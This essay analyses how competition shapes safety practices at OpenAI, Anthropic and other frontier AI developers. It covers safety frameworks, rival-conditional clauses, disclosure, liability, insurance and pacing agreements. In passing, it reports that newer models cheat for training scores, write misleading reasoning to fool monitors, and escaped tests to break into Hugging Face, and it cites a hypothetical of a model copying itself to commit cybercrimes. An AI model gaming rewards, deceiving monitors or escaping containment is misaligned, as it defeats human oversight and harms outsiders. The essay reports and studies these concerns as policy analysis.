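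Jacob Coxon worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned in September, saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that the industry was "gambling with our lives". According to an opinion column by Sharma and Monalisa, he argued that a company can recognise the danger of going too fast and still carry on because a competitor will not stop. Some of his colleagues at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what he said.

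Coxon is an insider who alleges competitive pressure. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, and giving up that money makes him more credible about his own beliefs. It does not establish that managers dropped a particular safeguard because of a rival, and his public statements are mostly about the logic of the race.

Also in September, Anthropic's head of alignment said that AI was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, according to Головне в Україні's *В OpenAI та Anthropic побоюються, що нові моделі ШІ можуть стати надто*. On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

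They described two technical problems. First, more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat for a high score in training. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the newest models show less of it, and some have written misleading reasoning that looks acceptable to a monitor. If they are right, the research is losing one of its remaining human checks as models take on more of the work.

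Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the Axios report does not name them. This too is an allegation, and it concerns what leaders might do rather than anything they have done. Outsiders can't test the claims about the models either, because the models are secret. But two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than a single disgruntled employee, and METR's work independently supports the claim that Anthropic has stronger models than it sells, though METR did not study OpenAI.

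OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and now demands stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. Anthropic said it was prepared to hold a model back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed to a recent delay in starting to train one. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Some people at the companies favour a compromise in which they stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. A company that did this would give up sales but keep the benefit to its research. The feedback loop between its models and its research would therefore continue, with fewer outsiders able to notice a problem. Rivals would also see less of one another's progress, which makes a truce harder to keep in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

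## Safety promises and disclosures that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for, what they do when they find them, and when they hold a model back. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one. Several of them allow themselves to do less if a rival does less, so the strength of their promises depends partly on what they know about each other.

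### From a threshold to a decision

A framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. The company tests new models for that ability. If a model has it, or the company cannot show that it doesn't, the framework calls for certain safeguards. Senior managers then decide whether the safeguards are good enough for the company to go on.

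OpenAI went through these steps with Astra. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that after several days of tests, it could not rule out that the unfinished model was at the Critical level. More tests confirmed the rating, and OpenAI added stronger safeguards before the September release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

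Thresholds can be hard to define. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if the pace of progress doubles, AI plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example. If a normal year brings three times as much computing and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is 9-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

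On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it had said it did not think that model met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models. Forecasts are a sensible basis, because benchmark results come after the research that produced them. But Anthropic has not published its forecasts, so outsiders cannot check the decision.

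At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests and reports that outsiders review, but it does not have to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic changed its policy partly because the old rules discouraged it from declaring that its models had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. It declared this threshold reached less than nine months after removing the promise to pause. The timing fits that explanation, but Anthropic's models had also improved a great deal in the meantime.

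### What each company may do if a rival goes ahead

The other large developers have similar documents: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) and its predecessors, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. The table compares how the six companies treat a rival with weaker safeguards.

| Company | Version | Effect of a rival's weaker safeguards |
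|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | "we may adjust our requirements", under conditions |
| Anthropic | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about its strictest recommendations |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Its own adoption of the rules may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | Thresholds cover only harm that its model would "uniquely enable" |
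| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers a model's "marginal capability uplift" over tools already available |
| xAI | August 2025 | Numerical limits that do not move with rivals' conduct |

Meta and Microsoft consider marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what already exists, so they do not need a clause about competitors. Once a rival has released a model that can help someone build a weapon, a second model with the same ability no longer "uniquely" enables that, so Meta's limit can loosen without a rule change. This wording is from Meta's 2025 framework. Meta released a successor in April 2026 and may no longer follow the earlier wording.

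Google DeepMind has also replaced the version of its framework that contained the condition in the table. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes a stronger security standard in the newest version but finds that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. Leaders with that much discretion can take rivals into account even if no clause mentions them. xAI's limits are firmer in form but can be lenient; one requires a model to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty.

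OpenAI said that before using its clause it would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn’t much of a commitment".

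In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. When OpenAI rated Astra two weeks later, it still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs. A rival with the same chips and no such monitoring could do about a fifth more of the same work. The clause would let OpenAI reduce that sort of disadvantage, but OpenAI has instead tightened its safeguards since the July break-in.

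In 2023, Anthropic committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outgrew its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. Version 3.0 of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic had already reserved the right to relax its rules if a competitor ignored similar ones, but pausing had been the default until version 3.0.

The current version obliges Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first arises if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second arises if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic must then contain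 the risk at least as well as they do, and delay until it can.

Neither duty applies in the most likely case, where several companies are close together and nobody knows how careful the others are. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, and clarified in April that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026). If it justifies going ahead by the danger that rivals already pose, it must describe those rivals' models and safeguards in its risk report. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

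OpenAI and Anthropic place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has gone ahead without equal ones. Anthropic has to delay only when it has good evidence that its rivals are behind or careful.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish separate frameworks to comply with new laws. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that Anthropic's compliance framework contains nothing binding about models it uses only internally.

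### How a false belief releases two companies

If companies A and B each promise to hold back unless the other goes ahead, either restraint or racing can last, depending on what each thinks the other is doing. The same is true in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range.

In practice A has to guess. Let q be the probability, in A's opinion, that B has secretly gone ahead. If B is in fact holding back, A is better off by g if it holds back too, because the truce survives. If B has gone ahead, A is worse off by l if it holds back. A therefore keeps its promise only as long as

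(1 − q) × g ≥ q × l, or q ≤ g/(g + l)

If being left behind is three times as bad as ending a truce needlessly, the limit is 25 percent.

Now A hears a rumour that B is training a much larger model without the promised safeguards. Suppose A had thought this 10 percent likely. Suppose also that such a rumour would reach A 90 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule,

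q = (0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3

The rumour is probably false, but its 1/3 chance of being true is above the limit, so A goes ahead. B had kept its promise, but goes ahead too when it sees A do so. After that, each can truthfully say that the other is going ahead.

More companies make such a mistake more likely. If each of n companies has a probability f of making one in any month, a truce survives m months with probability

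(1 − f)ⁿᵐ

If each company independently has a 2 percent chance each month of ending a truce, a truce between two companies has a 62 percent chance of lasting a year. With six companies, the chance falls to 23 percent.

OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment could help, because a wrongly suspected rival would have a chance to respond. A company may also hold back without knowing whether its rivals are doing the same. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused training this autumn without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards, even though the pause hurt its competitive position.

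### Whether stopping alone changes anything

Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that a careful company can make the world less safe if it stops while others continue. Calvin attributes a shorter version of this argument to the company: "you can’t do safety from second place". If only the careful company stopped, Anthropic says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

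The first half of this argument is strong for misuse. An attacker can pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so if three models are equally capable and equally poorly protected, withdrawing one changes little. But each of the three companies can truthfully say this about its own model, so judging them by marginal risk holds none of them responsible for a danger they create together.

Accidents are different, because each company adds its own risk. Suppose three companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of a model. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. If a careful company stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. It would stay at 27 percent only if the departure raised the other two companies' chances from 10 to 14.6 percent each. For that to happen, the careful company's research and example would have to have been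 cutting its rivals' risk by almost a third.

A company that stops may also speed up its rivals by leaving them its customers and researchers. But in Gan's model, one company's restraint lowers the risk somewhat. The model leaves out any influence the careful company has on its rivals' precautions, and that influence is the part of Anthropic's defence that is hardest to test.

Some evidence suggests that companies influence each other's safety measures. Other developers adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities a few months after Anthropic restricted Mythos. But these companies faced the same dangers and governments, so they might have acted similarly anyway. Influence can also weaken safety promises. If rivals copied Anthropic's framework, they may also copy its decision to drop the promise to pause.

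Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next frontier model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. thezvi had concluded from the company's October prospectus that it would not slow down alone. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and said it had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

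Announcing the six-week pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. That is hard to reconcile with the defence that one company's caution changes nothing. Leads are so short that pausing for six weeks is a real concession. The defence is more convincing for a pause of a year or more, because rivals could pull far ahead in that time. No leading company has tried a pause that long.

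Any company that considers itself more careful than its competitors can make the same argument, much as Altman did about Google in 2015, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop.

### What companies no longer publish

Companies can keep conditional promises more easily if they know what their rivals are doing, but competition gives them reasons to publish less. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI described the model's size, design and sources of training data. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld all of these, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Both are reasons to withhold details, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI would have disclosed without competitors.

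In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months and had made approval to publish harder to get. According to current and former staff, the company wanted to keep its advantage over rivals. A delay can also slow the spread of dangerous techniques, but it loses the calming effect that immediate publication has in Gan's model.

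Although some system cards have appeared late or covered only part of a model family, Anthropic's longest cards run to more than 200 pages and contain far more about a model's behaviour than OpenAI's 2023 cards did. But companies seldom disclose what went into a model, such as the data and computing used to train it.

Meta's change was the most visible. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued for open-weight models, partly because Meta, unlike its closed competitors, did not depend on selling access to its models. Meta released Llama 4 with open weights in April 2025, but a year later it launched its new flagship, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. Competition can explain both decisions. A company that is behind can hurt the leaders by giving away what they charge for, but it has more reason to keep its weights private if it hopes to lead. Keeping them private lets Meta correct or withdraw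 a model, but it also prevents independent researchers from examining the model's parameters or testing it without Meta's permission.

### Scores, and an audit of old promises

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose. Its researchers check 100 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company describes its training data, computing and product's effects, and let the company contest the result. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. A panel of outside experts grades companies from A to F on about 35 indicators, using public information and the companies' survey answers.

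| Company | Transparency, May 2024 | Transparency, December 2025 | Safety grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 47 | 41 | C |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | not graded |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | C+ |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | D |
| xAI | not scored | 14 | D |

The average transparency score fell from 58 to about 41. Part of the drop comes from tougher criteria and a different group of companies, so the drop overstates how much individual companies changed. IBM scored 95 in December 2025, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the score covers. But IBM does not compete to have the most capable model, so it may lose less by being open.

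The safety grades depend more on judgement, and the institute that publishes them campaigns for slower development. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Companies also get credit for publishing policies, so a company can improve its grade by describing its precautions better. Neither index isolates the effect of competition, since a company without rivals might also want to keep its data sources and accidents secret.

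Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing of their models and protection of the models' parameters against theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues audited the companies against a scoring rubric based on these commitments, looking for public evidence on each point.

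The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. On protecting model parameters, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still protect its parameters, because it has good reason not to describe its security in detail. But a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise often has little more to go on than the same public evidence.

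## Market forces that reward caution

A company may also take precautions because they are good for business. The argument that competition makes AI safer rests on four claims: customers prefer reliable systems, they can tell which systems are reliable, a company that does harm suffers for it, and employees and investors favour careful companies. How far each claim holds depends on the kind of harm. A coding assistant may delete its user's files, a model may help a thief rob strangers, or, more rarely, a system might escape from its developer and shut down a country's hospitals.

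### What customers can see

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects competition to produce plenty of safety work on frequent faults that cost customers money or discourage them from buying, because customers can tell which product is to blame and switch to another. A programmer whose files have disappeared, for example, can switch the same day. Hallucination, in which a model presents invented claims as fact, is another such fault. A company that fixed it would win customers who do not yet trust AI with important work.

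Companies have also competed to take on their customers' legal risks. In June 2023 Adobe promised to pay business customers' legal bills if its image generator infringed someone's copyright. Microsoft made a similar promise for Copilot in September, and OpenAI followed in November. These promises protect the customer, but an artist whose work the model copied still has to sue.

Customers learn about common faults just by using a product. A business that gives 10,000 tasks a month to each of two models will see about 10 failures from a model that fails once in 1,000 tasks, and about 20 from one that fails twice as often. Within a few months it will know which is more reliable.

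That doesn't work for catastrophes. Suppose one company would cause a catastrophe once in 100 years on average, and its rival once in 50. The chance that neither causes one in the next five years is

e^(−5/100) × e^(−5/50) = 0.86

So there is an 86 percent chance that customers will see two spotless records and learn nothing about which company is safer.

Independent ratings can help buyers judge safety when experience can't. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Manufacturers redesign their cars to score well, but they concentrate on what the tests measure. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned its top rating for a crash on the driver's side, and only one protected the passenger as well as the driver. AI companies would probably respond to a safety rating in the same way, and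 nobody yet knows how to test a model for a catastrophe that has never happened.

When a model helps a thief, its customers have little reason to punish the company, since other people bear the loss.

Anthropic's success with businesses is weak evidence that buyers pay for safety. Invezz's *The new AI king* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI among business users in April 2026, reaching 34.4 percent of businesses in data from the expense-management firm Ramp. But Anthropic also had a very popular coding tool, Claude Code, and its growth slowed later that year when OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Comparing sales of two models with the same price and ability but different safety records would give better evidence.

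### How much harm costs a company

Software companies usually limit their liability to a customer by contract, often to the fees the customer paid over the past year. So when their software deletes a customer's files, the threat of losing the customer matters more than the threat of a lawsuit.

Outsiders have not signed such a contract and can sue for all their losses. In the United States, they generally have to prove that the company was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the harm. If a thief used the model, the company will argue that the thief is responsible. A 2024 European Union directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured person must prove a defect but not carelessness.

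In a catastrophe, damages run into another limit, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a precaution lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δ. Let D be the damage, A the most that the shareholders can lose, and q the chance that a court makes the company pay. Then

expected gain to the public = Δ × D

expected gain to the shareholders = q × Δ × (the smaller of D and A)

For an engineered pandemic that kills a million people, D is $10 trillion if preventing one death is worth $10 million, somewhat less than US government agencies assume. A is about $1.42 trillion, the value of Anthropic's shares at the end of November. A precaution that lowers the probability of the pandemic by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10 billion to the public but at most $1.4 billion to the shareholders, and half that if there is an even chance that the company escapes liability. If the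 precaution costs $2 billion, the shareholders are better off without it, although the public would gain five times what it costs.

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might do. Using finances from mid-2025, Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a $20 billion claim, but that such a claim might bankrupt OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic has since built a reserve of about $237 billion, so a $20 billion claim would no longer threaten it, though a claim for trillions still would.

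Trout doubts that a lack of money is the main problem, and guesses that Altman and Musk would behave much the same if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. A company can go bankrupt by falling behind its competitors as well as by losing a lawsuit. In a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, a company spends even less on precautions than its limited assets alone would suggest when poor profits are the more likely cause of bankruptcy. There is some evidence for this outside AI, including a 1990 study in which the economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents.

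Amodei wants to keep liability alongside new safety laws, and he does not want compliance with those laws alone to protect a company from lawsuits. He also does not think liability is enough by itself. thezvi agrees on both points, because a company's incentives do not match the public's.

### Insurance and the risks companies neglect

An insurer can charge riskier companies more, so that a company pays now for harm it might cause much later. It can also inspect the company, demand precautions and pay for safety research. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident, and so less reason to be careful. Insurance makes people safer only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

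According to Trout, existing insurance policies probably cover most of the small accidents that AI causes now, although insurers have begun to exclude some of them. Catastrophes are largely uninsured. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any one claim.

Trout concludes that competition leads AI companies to neglect rare, very large accidents that mostly harm outsiders. Work on these dangers does not reliably make a product more attractive, and much of it is basic research, which a company pays for in advance and its rivals can then use. In one of Trout's examples, a model copies itself to other computers during a test and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. Seven months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face.

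The direct evidence that companies neglect safety is weaker than the theoretical case. Trout cites reports of hurried testing and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted more priority for safety research. Fewer experts chose "much more" when the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. That may mean they worried most about catastrophes, but it does not show whether competition caused the neglect. Results from other industries conflict. A 1986 study found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later research contradicted it.

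Insurance premiums alone would give companies little reason to be more careful. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. If the chance of a claim for the full amount is one in 1,000 each year, a fair annual premium is $20 million. A company that halved that chance would save $10 million a year, which is what Anthropic takes in as revenue in little more than an hour.

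An insurer would have more power if companies needed its approval to operate. Trout therefore proposes that governments require the main AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned jointly by the developers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurer in this field, and so has a stake in the idea, though the company did not fund the research.

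The model is the American nuclear industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, operators realised that one careless company could turn the public against all of them, so they founded an institute that inspects plants. Their mutual insurer covers only members of the institute and considers its inspections when setting premiums. Trout credits this system with a substantial improvement in safety.

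The comparison has weak points. The operators had liability insurance before 1979, and it did not prevent the accident. The institute could rely on a government regulator that could close a plant. Most American electricity companies were regional monopolies at the time, so they lost no customers by sharing what they had learned, whereas AI companies would be helping direct rivals.

AI companies, like nuclear operators, depend on public opinion of their whole industry. If an accident made people distrust all AI, a company with a fifth of the market would bear about a fifth of the lost business, and its rivals would bear the rest. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such an accident.

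### What the break-ins of 2026 cost

The AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026 harmed outsiders, so these incidents provide some evidence about whether such harm is expensive for the developer. OpenAI's clearest costs came from its own decisions to pause training and testing for 11 days and to add expensive new monitoring.

Anthropic's sales kept growing after it disclosed its own break-ins. Sales ran at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site, cites an estimate by the brokerage GF Securities that the rate had reached about $81 billion by the end of October. The company still had a record stock market listing in November. Some customers may have left because of the break-ins, but a company that cannot meet demand can easily replace them.

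The strongest public reaction came from former supporters of Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day trading began, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Their complaint went well beyond the break-ins, as they wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

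An earlier accident did far more harm to the company involved. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because the company had not been open about what happened. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and blamed growing competition and the cost of expansion. Meanwhile Waymo, Google's sister company, expanded its own service.

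The market did favour the company with the better safety record here, but only after a regulator had taken away its rival's permit to operate on the road. A frontier AI company needs no such permit to sell a model in the United States.

### Recruits and the race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but he believes a careful company can counteract it by starting a race to the top. Such a company publishes safety techniques that others can use and attracts talented people with its good practices, which gives competitors a reason to adopt the same practices.

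His main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

Competition for safety-minded researchers could plausibly lead companies to adopt cheap safety practices. Companies have paid individual researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company might spend $10 million a year on outside testing if that attracted a few good recruits. It is much less likely to delay a model to attract them if the delay would lose it more than $1 billion in sales. The pressure also weakens if safety-minded researchers all join one company, because its rivals can then hire people who care more about pay or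 computing power.

thezvi likes the tactic but sees a way for it to mislead. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise the practice for that reason, and a rival would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Amodei's account is also that of an interested party, and he names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them.

The spread of safety frameworks partly supports his theory. OpenAI published one in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had already asked leading companies for safety policies before its summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs that February. A government deadline explains this timing better than Anthropic's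 example does.

A clearer case is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with access like an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI soon promised the same. The White House accord later that month recommended similar steps for the whole industry. thezvi praises both promises but writes that the evaluators' access has fallen short of an employee's, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Competition may have helped the practice spread, but it also limited what the evaluators could see.

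Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in that a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and believes its record justifies the strategy. He adds in a footnote that a company that is not in front can still lead others to better practices, though less powerfully.

thezvi turns this admission against him. Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and it draws its rivals into both. If a company can improve its rivals' practices from second place, it has less need to be first. thezvi also considers the "top" in Amodei's race far too low, so that even if every company reached Anthropic's standards, they would still be unprepared for the systems they are hurrying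 to build.

The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous those systems will be. Amodei thinks that careful work can make the risks very small. If he is right, spreading good practices could be worth some acceleration, but the lost time matters more if nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. The practices that spread most easily through hiring are also the cheap and visible ones, which may do little to prevent a rare catastrophe.

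### Anthropic's shares after the delay

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the six-week delay in training, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's market value. Some commentators concluded that investors reward caution.

Several other things may have raised the price that day. The share was about to join stock indexes run by MSCI, so funds that track those indexes had to buy it. There was also speculation about strong November sales, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, notes that bargain hunters had reason to buy because the price had fallen below the original $83 the week before. Other technology shares rose too, with Alphabet up 7.4 percent.

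Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and shares in several cybersecurity companies jumped. If that report raised Anthropic's price, investors were rewarding the company for having a powerful model rather than for being careful.

The timing of the gain does not clearly show that the delay caused it either. Investors usually react to a public announcement within minutes, but Nolan reports that the shares were up only about 7 percent when the market opened, so more than half of the day's gain came later. The shares had traded for six days before the announcement, too few to establish how much they normally move in a day. On the last of those days, they rose roughly 11 percent, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

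Investors also had little reason to mind such a short delay. Even if it wasted $4.3 billion of computing and lost Anthropic $1.6 billion in sales, the total would be about 0.4 percent of the company's value. That loss would be too small to notice in a share price that moves by 10 percent in a day, whether or not investors admired the decision.

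## Slowing down by agreement or by law

Several leaders of frontier companies now say that AI development should not outpace safety work. A company can act on this by slowing down alone, agreeing with its rivals to slow down together, or supporting a law that binds them all.

### One company alone

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 because it first wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

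Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of "more than a month". The blogger accepts that Anthropic moved something in its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

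Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, two weeks without it set the company back about five days. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

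OpenAI paused work only after something had gone wrong. It paused part of its training in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, and again in September, after another agent got past its restrictions. During one security effort it also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. These pauses were costly, but Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence that a company will slow down before an accident.

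Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Meta said it had held Muse back for several months, but the models were in its products by December. Musk publicly agreed with Amodei in September but did not announce a delay at xAI.

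Anthropic and OpenAI also kept selling new models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and both companies launched flagships in November. Their pauses have mostly affected unreleased models. In Gan's model, one company's restraint brought only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. If that is right, even a company that gave up far more would achieve little alone.

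### When mutual restraint can last

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, who then worked at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out conditions for cooperation. A company is more likely to hold back if it trusts its rivals to do the same. It also helps if all companies would gain a lot by holding back together and lose a lot if they all raced, and if a company would lose little by holding back alone and gain little by racing alone.

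The table gives invented payoffs for two companies, with A's first in each pair:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| A races | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 7 instead of 6 if B holds back, and 3 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 3 each, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. Trust does not help here, because a company would still race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

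Suppose instead that racing alone brings only 5, perhaps because customers avoid a company that breaks a truce. Neither company now gains by abandoning mutual restraint. But neither gains by abandoning a mutual race, so A's choice depends on t, the probability that B will hold back. A holds back if

6t + 1(1 − t) ≥ 5t + 3(1 − t), or t ≥ 2/3

Changing any one of the four payoffs by 1 in favor of holding back lowers the trust needed from two thirds to a half. For example, a company that holds back alone could get 2 instead of 1, or each company could get 2 instead of 3 when both race.

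Askell and colleagues suggest joint research on safety, more openness to outside scrutiny, rewards for meeting standards, and correcting false beliefs about rivals, which can end an agreement even when everyone is keeping it.

The employees who signed the letter of July 2026 described this problem as "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). By pacing, they meant something short of stopping. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes AI safety worker Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off.

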